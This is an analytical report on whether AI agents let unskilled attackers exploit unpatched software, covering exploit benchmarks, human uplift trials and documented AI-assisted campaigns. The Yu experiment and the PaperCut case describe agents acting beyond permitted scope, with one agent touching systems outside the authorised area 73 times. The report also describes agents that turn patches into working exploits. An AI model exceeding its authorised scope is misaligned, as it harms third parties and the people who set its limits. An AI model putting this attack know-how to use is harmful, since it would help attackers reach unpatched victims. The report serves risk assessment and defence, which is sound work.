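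Mythos Preview's 18 successes in ExploitBench show that AI can exploit V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. But Chrome puts another barrier between V8 and the rest of the computer, so an attacker who takes control of V8 would normally need at least one more exploit to read a visitor's files.

Firefox is also a hard target. EconoTimes quotes Brian Grinstead, a Firefox engineer, as saying it began 2026 as "one of the world's most hardened and scrutinized codebases". OpenAI had tested its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on Firefox and on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. That model found flaws and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but never assembled a complete one. Greater hacking skill alone probably doesn't explain why GLM-5.3 did better, because the goals, budgets and instructions were different, and any of these can decide whether a model succeeds.

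A success rate measured on one product is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another, even when both are web browsers with large security teams. Unpatched software varies much more than two browsers do, from a plug-in that a single volunteer maintains, with a flaw that GPT-4 could exploit for a few dollars in 2024, to Chrome. Most of the software on forgotten servers has received far less scrutiny than either browser, which suggests that models would find it easier to exploit. The main reason for doubt is that an attacker can download a browser and practise on it, but may have trouble getting a copy of a specialised hospital system.

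### 948 flaws in Linux

OpenAI tested its cyber model on a larger scale against the Linux kernel, which a large share of the world's servers run. *A thousand fewer paths to root* (OpenAI, 4 November 2026) describes an automated system that looks for flaws, checks that they are real, tries to exploit them and writes patches. In one run, it produced working exploits and patches for 948 flaws at a cost of $1.2 million, or roughly $1,280 per flaw according to *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026).

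EconoTimes reports that the system reproduced 1,724 flaws, so the 948 it exploited give a success rate of 55%. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had exploited 166 with the same research software. The newer model exploited 5.7 times as many, and most of that increase probably came from the model, since the software around it stayed the same.

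The 55% success rate leaves out flaws that the system failed to find or reproduce, so it is higher than the rate for all flaws in the kernel would be. It also counts as failures the 776 flaws that the system reproduced but did not exploit. Some of those may be impossible for anyone to exploit, since many programming errors can crash a machine without giving an attacker control of it.

Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) reports that the system found the 1,724 flaws itself, so 55% is not a success rate for published flaws either. Only about a third were already under public discussion, according to Fadilpašić's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (2026). Starting from a published description would save the model the search, so the rate for known flaws could be higher and the cost lower. But this is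 a guess, because flaws already described may differ from the rest in other ways.

More importantly, all 948 flaws allow only "local privilege escalation", meaning that a person who already has limited access to a machine can gain full control of it. The attacker in the dental example would first have to get into the server some other way. The Linux result shows that a model can write many difficult exploits, but it is only indirect evidence about whether a model can write exploits that gain entry to a machine.

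The result also helps defenders. OpenAI sent Linux's maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. In separate work on Firefox, its researchers documented 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla rated high-severity.

### Help that a real attacker would not have

Specialists prepared all of these tests. Epoch wanted to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, and it gave GLM-5.3 brief instructions. But experienced researchers had built the environment the model worked in, and they had spent most of the $100,000 before they had a setup that produced an attack for $1,000. A beginner would have to do that work or get a model to do it. In Fang's study, the researchers had already installed the vulnerable software and confirmed that each flaw was present. They gave up on some flaws because the software would not run properly, and a beginner would have the same problems.

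ExploitBench gives the agent even more help. It provides several ready-made versions of V8, some built to show exactly what went wrong, and an automatic grader that the agent can use without limit to see which checkpoints an attempt has passed. Anyone attacking a stranger's server has to judge progress from the server's replies, which may be misleading or absent. An attacker can avoid part of this problem by practising on a private copy, if one is available.

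The models were also given details of their targets. Epoch gave GLM-5.3 the exact version of Firefox, and Fang's agent received the description of a flaw that was certain to be present. On the internet, an attacker often can't tell whether a server runs the affected version or whether its settings make the flaw unreachable, so a failed attempt may mean that the flaw is missing or unreachable, or that the exploit is wrong. In a test, the agent can treat every failure as a problem with the exploit and keep trying.

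Nobody was defending the test systems, so a failed attempt used only a little computing time, and Fang and colleagues could count a success if any of five attempts worked. An organisation that monitors its servers may notice an attack after one failed attempt, so the 40% success rate for a single attempt is closer to what an attacker could expect. Crashes are also easy to notice. Anthropic notes in its study of patches that a real campaign also takes time and money to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. But it thinks that the biggest obstacle for attackers used to be the shortage of people who could write exploits, and that the best models have largely removed that obstacle.

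The tests can still underestimate the models, even though they give them help. Lee and Brumley stopped each run after 300 turns, but a patient attacker could keep going. On the one flaw where GPT-5.5 succeeded, it got further with OpenAI's own agent software than with the plain set-up that every model shared. With OpenAI's software, it ran its own code, which no other public model managed on any flaw. Coaching during a run did not seem to give models new abilities, but it sometimes saved time and money.

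The test results also go out of date quickly. In May 2026, Lee and Brumley described building exploits for well-defended software as an emerging ability that public models did not reliably have. By the end of October, Epoch had built six such exploits with a model that anyone could download.

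## Can people without training get that result from a model?

People without training mostly could not carry out successful attacks with the chatbots of 2025. In RAND's randomised trial for AISI, AI seemed to help novices with the easiest attack, but almost nobody finished the harder ones. In 2026, RAND's researchers gave the same exercises to AI agents, which solved all of them quickly and cheaply. It is less certain that novices would get the same result, because the researchers ran the agents themselves.

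### How a trial measures uplift

Uplift is the difference between people's results with AI and without it. To measure it, researchers recruit people, assign them at random to work with or without AI, set everyone the same task and compare the two groups' results. If 30% of people succeed without AI and 45% succeed with it, the uplift is 15 percentage points.

AI's effect on a person is the difference between their result with AI, *Y*(1), and their result without it, *Y*(0). Researchers cannot observe both, because someone who has already solved a task cannot come to it fresh. They can instead randomly assign people to work with or without AI. This makes the two groups alike on average, so the difference between their average results estimates the average of *Y*(1) − *Y*(0).

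If people choose for themselves whether to use AI, comparing users with non-users may only show what kind of people chose it. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in a 2026 hacking competition used AI agents. The agents may have helped, but the best teams may also have been the first to adopt them.

A model's own score does not measure uplift either, because it leaves out what people can do without the model. If an agent solves 90% of the exercises in a test, it gives no uplift to an expert who would have solved them anyway. A model that fails every exercise on its own might still help someone by explaining an error message.

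*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested how well a new AI agent and ten professionals could find weaknesses in a live university network of about 8,000 computers. The agent came second overall, ahead of nine of the professionals, and some versions of it cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. This is strong evidence of what the agent can do, but the study did not measure how much the agent would help anyone who used it, including a novice.

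The word "uplift" causes some confusion. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that RAND has used it for any gain in human performance from AI, while AISI's usage concerns bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, which involves no human participants.

In 2024, Meta ran an early study of whether AI helps people hack. It involved 62 employees, half of them experts in attacking systems and half technical staff without that expertise (*CYBERSECEVAL 3*, 2024). They attempted one hacking challenge with only the internet, then a similar one with Meta's Llama 3 model as well. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that neither group gained significantly from the model. Everyone used the model second, so practice could have made it look more useful than it was, which makes the lack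 of improvement more convincing. But the volunteers had to be familiar with a Linux terminal, so even those without hacking expertise knew more than most people do.

### RAND's trial with chatbots

AISI commissioned RAND to measure how much AI helps people below expert level. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues had 157 participants work on three attack chains, each a series of steps that make up an attack. The chains covered network operations, exploiting an operating system, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Participants had eight hours, and half of them could use AI models as chatbots. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

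On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. The uplift estimates were generally not statistically significant for either group. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, including the technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seems to have given people some basic skills, the motivation to keep going, or both. Such help may only slightly increase the number of people who finish. For example, if a novice has a 40% chance of passing the first of four steps and a 50% chance of passing each of the others, the chance of finishing is 5%. If AI doubles the chance of passing the first step to 80%, the chance of finishing also doubles, but only to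 10%.

Among people who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These differences were not significant either, and with so few finishers they could be due to chance. They are also hard to interpret because they leave out everyone who failed. If AI helped some weaker participants finish, they would have lowered the AI group's average speed, and the true gain for any one person could be larger than these figures.

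Refusals made the AI less useful. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer at least once, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore tested commercial models with their safeguards working, and people may have got more from the same models without them.

### What an insignificant result can rule out

A difference is usually called statistically significant if one at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time if AI had no effect. When a result is not significant, chance remains a plausible explanation, but AI may still have made a difference.

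A trial of this size leaves a lot of uncertainty about AI's effect. If 19 of 40 novices with AI finished a chain, compared with 12 of 40 without it, the difference would be 17.5 percentage points, about the same as RAND found on its easiest chain. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, would run from −3.5 to +38.5 points. AI could have slightly lowered the novices' success rate or more than doubled it.

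A trial this small would also usually miss a real effect. If AI raised completion from 30% to 48%, a trial with 40 novices in each group would find a significant difference only about 39% of the time. Finding one 80% of the time would take about 110 novices in each group, more than the total number of people in RAND's trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would raise the number needed to about 190 in each group.

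So the RAND trial neither proves that AI doesn't help novices nor establishes the 18 points as fact. Other evidence from that period favours a real but modest effect. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues found that novices got nearly one step further on average with code from mid-2025 models than with only the internet, across 101 attempts by 38 people.

The harder chains are more informative, because a result close to zero is fairly precise even in a small group. If none of 78 people with AI finishes a chain, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate for people like them is below about 4%. If two finish, it is still below about 8%. This rules out the idea that chatbots from 2025 let most novices carry out a difficult attack in a working day, but a success rate of 2% is still possible, and that would matter a lot if a million people tried.

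The way researchers run such a trial can also hide a real effect. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, warns that people in the group without AI may use it anyway. Search engines increasingly include it, and participants can use a chatbot at home. Either would make the two groups more alike, so the uplift would look smaller. The standard also notes that incentives can dramatically affect how well people perform. A volunteer who is bored after five hours may give up on an attack that a criminal expecting a ransom would continue.

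### The same challenges with agents

After the trial, Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. It solved every challenge in under an hour, at a total API cost of less than $20. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and intervened only minimally, to get past hung processes.

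Anyone could pay to use these models, so solving the exercises that nearly all of RAND's participants had failed did not require a restricted model such as Mythos Preview.

The difference from the earlier result is far too large to be due to chance. However, RAND used newer models and also had them work as agents instead of answering a person's questions, so the repeat cannot show how much each change contributed.

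A university hacking contest offers some evidence, because people and agents had the same models. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied 41 contestants who could use an AI assistant during the 24-hour event, which had 17 newly written challenges. They also ran several agents on the challenges without human help. The best agent, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, used about $95 in API costs and scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, which would have placed it second among the human teams.

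The same agent scored 4,300 points with Opus 4.1, enough for fifth place. RAND's participants had used Opus 4.1 as a chatbot, among other models, so it's likely that models already had much of the ability in 2025 and that people were failing to use it. The newer models matter too, since the agent scored only 1,100 points with the much weaker Haiku 3.5. The comparison slightly favours the agents, which had up to three attempts at each challenge with each model.

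The contestants' chat logs help explain the gap. Most contestants had said beforehand that they would want to understand a command before running it, but they rejected fewer than 1% of the assistant's suggestions. The median time between the assistant suggesting a command or code and the contestant replying with the output was 23 seconds. Contestants were mainly copying text between the model and the computer. An agent doesn't need a person to do this, and a beginner may leave out the important line of an error message.

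Small mistakes in passing information to the model add up over a long task. If an attack takes 20 exchanges and a beginner passes on the necessary information 95% of the time, they have about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of completing all 20 without a mistake. Many mistakes can be fixed, but beginners are especially bad at fixing them.

### What the agent still left to the user

Sperisen and colleagues recruited no novices for the repeat. Because the prompts required no expertise, they infer that people without any could do the same. The inference is reasonable, but a researcher who knows an exercise can write a simple prompt that is also clear and complete, and can tell when the agent has stopped making progress. A novice might describe the wrong goal, or wait an hour for a process that hung after two minutes.

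The novice would also have to install the agent. Sperisen and colleagues accept that some non-technical users may find this daunting, but they expect it to become easier quickly, partly because chatbots can talk people through it. This seems right, since installing a program is a common task with good instructions, and a person only has to do it once.

Choosing a target may still be an obstacle for novices. RAND's exercises were capture-the-flag challenges, so participants were given a target. An agent could help someone find a vulnerable machine on the internet, but RAND did not test that.

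Success was also easy to recognise in the exercises, whereas on real systems AI often reports weaknesses that don't exist. In the test on the university network, 18% of the best agent's submissions were invalid. A professional has to remove these before writing a report. The problem is smaller for a thief, who can check whether the patient records have arrived. But a novice who can't tell a false report from a real one may waste days on a server that was never vulnerable.

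Each of these steps would stop some novices. Suppose that 70% of novices can install the agent, 80% of those can point it at a suitable target, the agent succeeds 90% of the time, and 90% of people then recognise and use what it has found. The overall success rate is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 45%. These percentages are guesses, and the 80% for targets could be far too high outside an exercise. But even if every step stops a fair number of people, the success rate could be many times higher than novices achieved with chatbots on RAND's harder chains.

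*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) describes the one detailed case of a novice working with an agent. An undergraduate used an open-source security agent on five challenges from Austria's national cybersecurity contest and solved four. The student's only hacking experience was one university course in cybersecurity, but they had worked for about six years running computer systems. The student was also one of the two researchers and had first practised with the agent on another competition's challenges. The case shows that someone can learn to attack practice systems with an agent without first learning to hack, but it is little evidence of what a person who has never used a command line could do.

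### Does skill still change the result?

If agents did everything, a novice and an expert with the same agent would get the same result. Several studies found that AI narrows the gap between them. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 novices and 24 experts on reverse engineering, which means figuring out what a program does without its source code. Each person analysed one program with AI and another without. AI raised the novices' rate of understanding by about 98%, to the level of the experts, who gained little. In some cases experts did worse with AI because it reported vulnerabilities that weren't there.

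The participants in that study were novices compared with professionals, but they were not untrained. They already had some experience of using AI for reverse engineering, and many were students with relevant training. Exploiting a program also takes more than understanding it.

The training company Hack The Box found a similar pattern in a November 2025 competition between 120 teams with AI agents and 958 without. According to the company's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, the AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the others overall, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5% of each group. The best team without AI solved all 36 challenges, four more than the best team with AI.

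Teams chose whether to use AI, so neither number measures uplift. The 3.2 also exaggerates the typical gap, because Hack The Box calculated a ratio for each challenge and then averaged the ratios. A challenge that 1% of ordinary teams and 8% of AI teams solved would count as an eightfold advantage. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the average solve rate was 27% with AI and 16% without, a ratio of about 1.7. Still, weaker teams plausibly gained more than the best teams, which had less room to improve.

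Other evidence suggests that skill still matters a lot. Among Tang's contestants, those who reported expertise in both security and AI tended to score highest. Of those with neither, 85% solved at most one challenge. But 64% of the people with little security knowledge and a lot of AI experience got intermediate or high scores, and 91% of them solved more than one challenge.

This doesn't establish that knowing how to use AI can replace knowing how to hack, because Tang and colleagues measured AI experience by how many security challenges people said they had already solved with AI. Someone who has solved ten has probably picked up some security knowledge along the way, and may have had a talent for it to start with. The study also had no comparison group without AI, so it can't show how those people would have done alone.

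In the logs, inexperienced users gave the assistant less information than experienced users did. People with little AI experience succeeded in 27% of the tasks they took to the assistant, compared with 62% for people with a lot. The inexperienced users also received 91% of the refusals. Some of the weakest teams kept resubmitting the whole challenge in the hope of a better answer, but this worked only 13% of the time. One contestant with no experience did much better by asking the assistant for explanations and using them in the next request. That person solved several challenges and finished second among the contestants with no experience.

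An agent collects its own information and doesn't need the user to decide what to ask at every turn, so it would remove some of these difficulties, but not all. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest experiment so far on what people add to an agent. The researchers recruited 40 people for a penetration test, an authorised attack that looks for weaknesses, and paired them by their experience of such work. One person in each pair, chosen at random, could use an agent running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network, and the researchers also let the agent try it alone.

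| | People without AI | People with AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score for weaknesses found | 27 | 66 | 76 |
| Mean number of weaknesses found | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Got into the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Acted on systems outside the permitted area | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes, 73 times |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. If AI made no difference, a result at least that lopsided would occur about 0.04% of the time. RAND had almost four times as many participants but found no difference as clear, because a large effect can show up even in a small trial, and because there is little to compare when nearly everyone fails a task.

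The agent alone scored more points than the average person working with AI, but it never got past the outer part of the network. People working with the agent did so in 13 of 20 cases. A model's score when working alone can therefore overestimate or underestimate what people will do with it, depending on whether one counts points or progress into the network. The 20 people intervened 1,131 times, and in almost half of those cases they told the agent what to do next. They intervened most often after a break-in, when they had to decide where to go from there.

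This suggests that skill matters less for getting in than for what follows. All 40 participants, with or without AI, broke into at least one machine in the outer network, and so did the agent. A novice who just left the agent running might have got that far and then stalled. However, the agent made only one run, so its result may have been bad luck, and a stronger model might have gone further. The highest score, 158, went to a participant working without AI. The participants also had testing experience, so the experiment doesn't show that a novice could have directed the agent as well as they did.

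Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with experience of penetration testing. Of the 159 who had used AI for it in the past year, 87% said they still had to intervene at least sometimes, and 75% said they substantially checked the AI's output before building on it. Professionals do this partly because they must not damage a client's systems or stray outside the area they have permission to test. In the experiment, people with AI strayed far more often than people without it. A novice attacker could ignore those limits, but would be more likely to be noticed.

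One explanation for these results is that the user's skill hardly matters when an agent can finish a task alone. Skill matters more when the task is slightly too hard for the AI, because a skilled user can supply the missing part and a novice often can't. In 2025, neither novices nor technical participants could complete RAND's harder chains with a chatbot, but by April 2026 an agent could finish them alone. For many products, an agent can probably now break into a neglected server through a published flaw on its own. In Yu's experiment, taking over a whole network was still slightly too hard for the AI alone.

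A trial that gave RAND's exercises to novices with agents would test this directly, and it could be small. If 5% of novices succeeded without AI and 40% succeeded with an agent, a trial with about 20 people in each group would detect the difference 80% of the time. Running the trial quickly would matter more than making it large, because models change fast. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had run uplift studies, and this was one of their recurring problems. RAND published its chatbot trial on 28 May 2026, and its own researchers had surpassed the result by 25 June.

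## Have unskilled attackers already done it?

None of the best-documented attacks up to November 2026 clearly shows a person without hacking skill using AI to exploit unpatched software at a real victim. Two come close. In one, an attacker with little skill got into hundreds of firewalls, but through weak passwords. In the other, AI agents exploited newly published flaws at hundreds of organisations, but the person directing them had probably run such campaigns before.

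An attack fits the claim only if it exploited a flaw with an available patch, the AI did work that used to require a skilled programmer, and the person directing the AI could not have done that work unaided.

| Case | Way in | What the AI did | What investigators know of the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| FortiGate firewalls, January–February 2026 | Weak passwords | Planned attacks and wrote programs | Low-to-medium skill |
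| PaperCut print servers, August–September 2026 | Flaws published four to six days earlier | Built exploits and ran the attack | Had attacked other products since July |
| Exploit-building system, reported November 2026 | Recently patched flaws in web applications, perhaps also guessed passwords | Wrote exploits from patches and ran them | Left notes in Russian; skill unknown |
| Espionage campaign, reported November 2025 | A flaw in a web server, in at least one case | Ran most of the attack | Able to build a custom attack system around a model |

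### Six hundred firewalls and weak passwords

The best evidence about an attacker's skill comes from Amazon's investigation of attacks on FortiGate firewalls, which control the traffic entering and leaving a network. Cybersecurity Dive dates Amazon's account to 20 February 2026, two days after the campaign ended. The attacker had left attack plans, victims' details and program code unencrypted on a server that anyone could reach, so Amazon could read the attacker's private notes.

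Those notes recorded the attacker's failed attempts to exploit known vulnerabilities. The attacker ran into patched systems, unreachable services, and versions that the flaw did not affect. An expert would have failed in most of these cases too, so the failures are weaker evidence about novices than they first appear. But the attacker also couldn't think of another way in when the standard approach failed.

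AI made up for much of this. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services, one for most of the planning and programming and another for help when stuck inside a particular network. The plans included time estimates and expected success rates, and referred to academic research on AI agents that attack systems. The programs were clumsy, with more work put into how the output looked than into what they did, and they broke in unusual conditions. But there were so many that AWS would normally have suspected a well-resourced team of developers.

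The attacker also got well past the firewalls. At several organisations, they took over the system that manages all user accounts and copied all the login details. They targeted backups too, which criminals often do before demanding a ransom. When a network was well defended, they moved on to an easier one.

This attacker could not repair a failed exploit, but by September AI agents were fixing their own mistakes in the middle of an attack.

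### The PaperCut campaign

PaperCut, which makes print-management software for schools and offices, published an advisory about its print-server software on Thursday 27 August 2026. GreyNoise, which runs a network of sensors that attract attackers, has reconstructed what one attacker did with it, timing some steps to the second.

The attacker started work on Monday 31 August at 14:44 UTC by downloading the advisory and copies of the software from before and after the patch. About 70 minutes later, the attacker's AI agents were comparing the two versions, writing exploits and testing them on servers in Africa. By 16:26 the attacker had a list of 1,005 possible targets. The attacker then built a small practice network with a vulnerable print server, and soon added eight invented users.

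The attacker breached the first real victim, in Australia, at 18:39, just under four hours after the work began. By 21:00 the attacker had administrator control of that victim's whole network. The main campaign began the next morning, when the agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the end of 2 September they had entered at least 440 print servers in 48 countries, belonging to 395 organisations that GreyNoise could name. Nearly half the servers were in education, probably because so many of PaperCut's customers are.

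The attacker collected login details from about 280 of the 440 servers and went on to get administrator control of the network at 12 organisations. Getting control took between five and 144 minutes, and at one American high school it took seven.

The attackers got in the way the claim describes, through known vulnerabilities for which the victims had not installed the available patch. The victims were hardly negligent, though. The first victim had four days to install it, two of them a weekend, and a technician who wanted to test the update for three weeks would have been far too late.

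It is less certain how much of the exploit was the AI's own work. GreyNoise states that the attacker used AI to develop it, but the attacker began by searching the internet for other people's published exploits. In *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, Riley (2026) reports that other attackers had already used the two flaws together as zero-days in late August. Riley also reports that security researchers, including some at the company Huntress, had used language models to produce working exploits within a day of disclosure. If one of these exploits was public by 31 August, the agents may have adapted it, and a script kiddie could perhaps have used it without the agents.

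The AI's part in the rest of the campaign is clearer. The attacker used hundreds of agents running a DeepSeek model. At one point the system found and fixed a bug in its own work and continued, which the FortiGate attacker had been unable to do in February.

The agents did not always do what the attacker wanted. The attacker had listed 28 countries to avoid, starting with Russia, China and Hong Kong. By GreyNoise's count, 20 of the 440 victim servers were in eight of those countries, including nine in South Africa and one in China. GreyNoise does not know why. Wrong location data might explain some of these cases, because the attacker used a downloaded database to look up each address's country.

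The attacker was probably not a novice. They had attacked five other makers' products since July, and their list of countries to avoid came from earlier campaigns. Practising on a private network first also suggests experience, although an agent could have proposed it.

However, a person could spend years breaking into companies with other people's tools without learning to write an exploit, and they would still be a novice in the sense that matters for the claim. To tell whether the agents supplied the skill, we would need to know what the attacker typed. The agents supplied it if the instruction was just "find a way in", but not if the attacker corrected the exploit line by line. GreyNoise's timeline mentions one moment when the system asked the attacker for permission to continue, but not how much guidance the attacker gave.

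GreyNoise is also more likely to detect attackers who target everything within reach, because they tend to hit the sensors it has spread across the internet. A beginner who used an AI agent once, against a single dental clinic, probably wouldn't hit any of them.

### An exploit builder on an open server

On 16 November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported a system that needed even less from its operator. Markovic (2026) describes the main finding in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*. Google's analysts found a set of AI agents on a server that its owner had left open to the internet. The agents were connected to several models, some commercial and some running locally. They compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch, looked for the flaw that the patch removed, wrote an exploit and ran it.

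Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate finding and exploiting flaws with no human involved. Riley notes that two months earlier, Google had reported seeing no fully autonomous attack system in use against real targets.

Of all the cases, this design comes closest to what the claim about novices requires. Someone still has to set up the system, but once it is running, nobody has to understand the flaw or the exploit. It also targets known vulnerabilities. Google's analysts think this may be more efficient for attackers than looking for zero-days, because a patch limits how much code the model has to search.

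There is less evidence that it worked. The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, and the server held data stolen from victims. But the server also held scripts for guessing passwords, so the stolen data may have come from password guessing. A label in the configuration file described the exploit builder as a "pilot", which suggests that the operator was still trying it out.

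Another comment in that file, written in Russian, was an instruction to enter the access keys for the models "right here, not in the chat". A chatbot may have written the file, including this instruction to its user. In that case the operator may have had AI build the whole system, and might not have been able to build it alone. This is a guess from a single line, which a colleague could equally have written. The server also held scripts for removing the hidden access that rival attackers had left on victims' machines, which isn't an obvious step for a beginner.

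Many AI-written exploits also fail. Markovic reports that defenders now face a flood of exploits from language models "that are claimed to work but don't". Someone who can read code can quickly discard these, but a novice has to test them or have an agent do it. A system that writes and tests exploits automatically can tolerate a high failure rate as long as the attempts are cheap.

In other cases from 2026, the attackers had more of a track record, or less is known about them. Google had earlier identified a criminal group with a zero-day exploit, which Google believed the group had developed with AI. Google may have stopped the group from using it on a large scale. The Next Web quotes Google as saying that this group had "a strong record of high-profile incidents and mass exploitation".

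A case from September sounds more like something a beginner could do, though it isn't clear that a beginner did it. ITPro describes a criminal who used an AI coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of instructions for agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in under six hours. The criminal had first broken into an organisation's cloud servers to run the operation from. The instructions were also ready in advance, and it is hard to judge the skill of whoever prepared them from a simple prompt.

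Google finds such cases through its own models, its investigations for clients and attackers' mistakes, such as the open server. The first two are more likely to reveal attackers who use Google's products or attack organisations that can pay for an investigation. The third is more likely to reveal careless attackers, and a similar mistake exposed the FortiGate case. If anything, that should make low-skilled attackers easier to find than skilled ones.

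### More AI-assisted attacks, but more exploitation?

Official British statements from November 2026 seem to contradict each other. On 3 November, according to Martin, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the discovery of flaws. On 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. Organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents in which attackers had used agent software built for authorised security testing.

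AI-assisted attacks can increase without the total number of attacks rising. Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 attacks a month and use AI agents in 50 of them. If they start using agents in another 150 of those attacks, the number of AI-assisted attacks quadruples while the total stays at 1,000. A rise in AI-assisted attacks shows a change in how attackers work, but it doesn't necessarily mean there are more victims.

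The attacks also don't have to involve unpatched software. The NCSC's examples of weaknesses that agents can find in minutes were a forgotten key and an unprotected API, neither of which a patch would fix. If many of the new incidents involve weaknesses like these, AI-assisted attacks could rise sharply while the exploitation of software flaws changes little.

Timing may explain part of the difference. The statement of 3 November accompanied the NCSC's annual review, which normally covers the year to the end of August. The PaperCut campaign began on the last day of that period, and the "marked rise" came later.

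Google's data suggests that exploitation has risen. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (30 September 2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of exploitation. Markovic reports that both disclosures and exploits nearly doubled between January and August. There were 22 zero-day exploits in August, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025, and an increase that large is very unlikely to be chance.

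But the number of exploits doesn't measure the number of victims, because one exploit may hit 395 organisations, as in the PaperCut campaign, while another may hit one or none. The claim about novices also doesn't cover zero-days. The most reasonable reading is that attackers were exploiting more flaws by late summer, but nobody had yet shown a matching increase in harm.

The NCSC's view of what the agents add is more relevant to novices. It said that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools provided "no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to", though they worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, and cost little to run at scale. The comparison is with a typical attacker. Someone who could not do a typical attacker's work would gain a lot from a tool that does it for them, even if the tool does nothing new. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited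 faster* (2026), the post that Martin was reporting on, is advice for organisations on defending themselves, and it makes little difference to a defender who the attacker is.

The known users of these tools are mostly not beginners. The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had used one of them since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals and other organisations. Martin reports that the attackers included criminals and state-sponsored groups. The same tool was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October. Google's analysts also saw suspected Chinese espionage groups experimenting with such software. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's technology chief, warned of a wave of urgent patches and attributed the growing risk to AI in the hands of "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals", as quoted in The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming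 ‘patch wave’*.

Agencies also follow spies and established criminals more closely than other attackers. A beginner's break-in at a small company may go unrecorded because the company doesn't notice it or doesn't report it.

### The people behind 832 banned accounts

AI companies can see what an attacker asked the AI for, which investigators of a break-in usually can't. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 80% of them had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

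The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 that combined the person's intent and skill, how much the model could contribute to the harm, and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

Most people used the model to prepare for attacks. About 69% used it to help build tools such as malware, but only 54 of the 832 (6.5%) used it to spread from one machine to others inside a network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832. In the second half of the year, the researchers saw more people of low and moderate skill using the model during live attacks.

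Skill was a poor guide to risk. It was part of the risk score, but its correlation with the rest of the score was only 0.28, which means that differences in skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in that remainder. It looks as though an unskilled person with Claude was nearly as dangerous as a skilled one.

There are two reasons to be careful with this correlation. The score measures what people asked for and what harm could follow, so two people can score the same even if only one of them gets into a system. Claude graded each person's skill from their prompts and tool use, and any mistakes would tend to make the correlation look weaker.

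The way Anthropic selected accounts could further weaken the link between skill and danger. Suppose 400 people misuse a model, 100 for each combination of skilled or unskilled and dangerous or harmless, so that skill and danger are unrelated. Suppose the company then notices everyone except the 100 who are both unskilled and harmless. Among the people it notices, half of the skilled and all of the unskilled are dangerous, so skill looks like a sign of safety only because the company missed the harmless unskilled people. Real detection is much less clear-cut, but it probably skews the result in the same direction, so the link between skill and danger among everyone who misuses Claude may well be stronger than 0.28.

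The rise from 33% to 56% has similar problems. Guru and colleagues admit that better detection may have contributed. Using an agent also scores higher than chatting, so scores could rise just because more people switched to agents, although the researchers found no meaningful difference in risk between users of different versions of the product. The 832 accounts were only those banned by Anthropic that the researchers chose because they had enough detail to classify. This leaves out anyone whose activity was brief or vague, as a beginner's might be.

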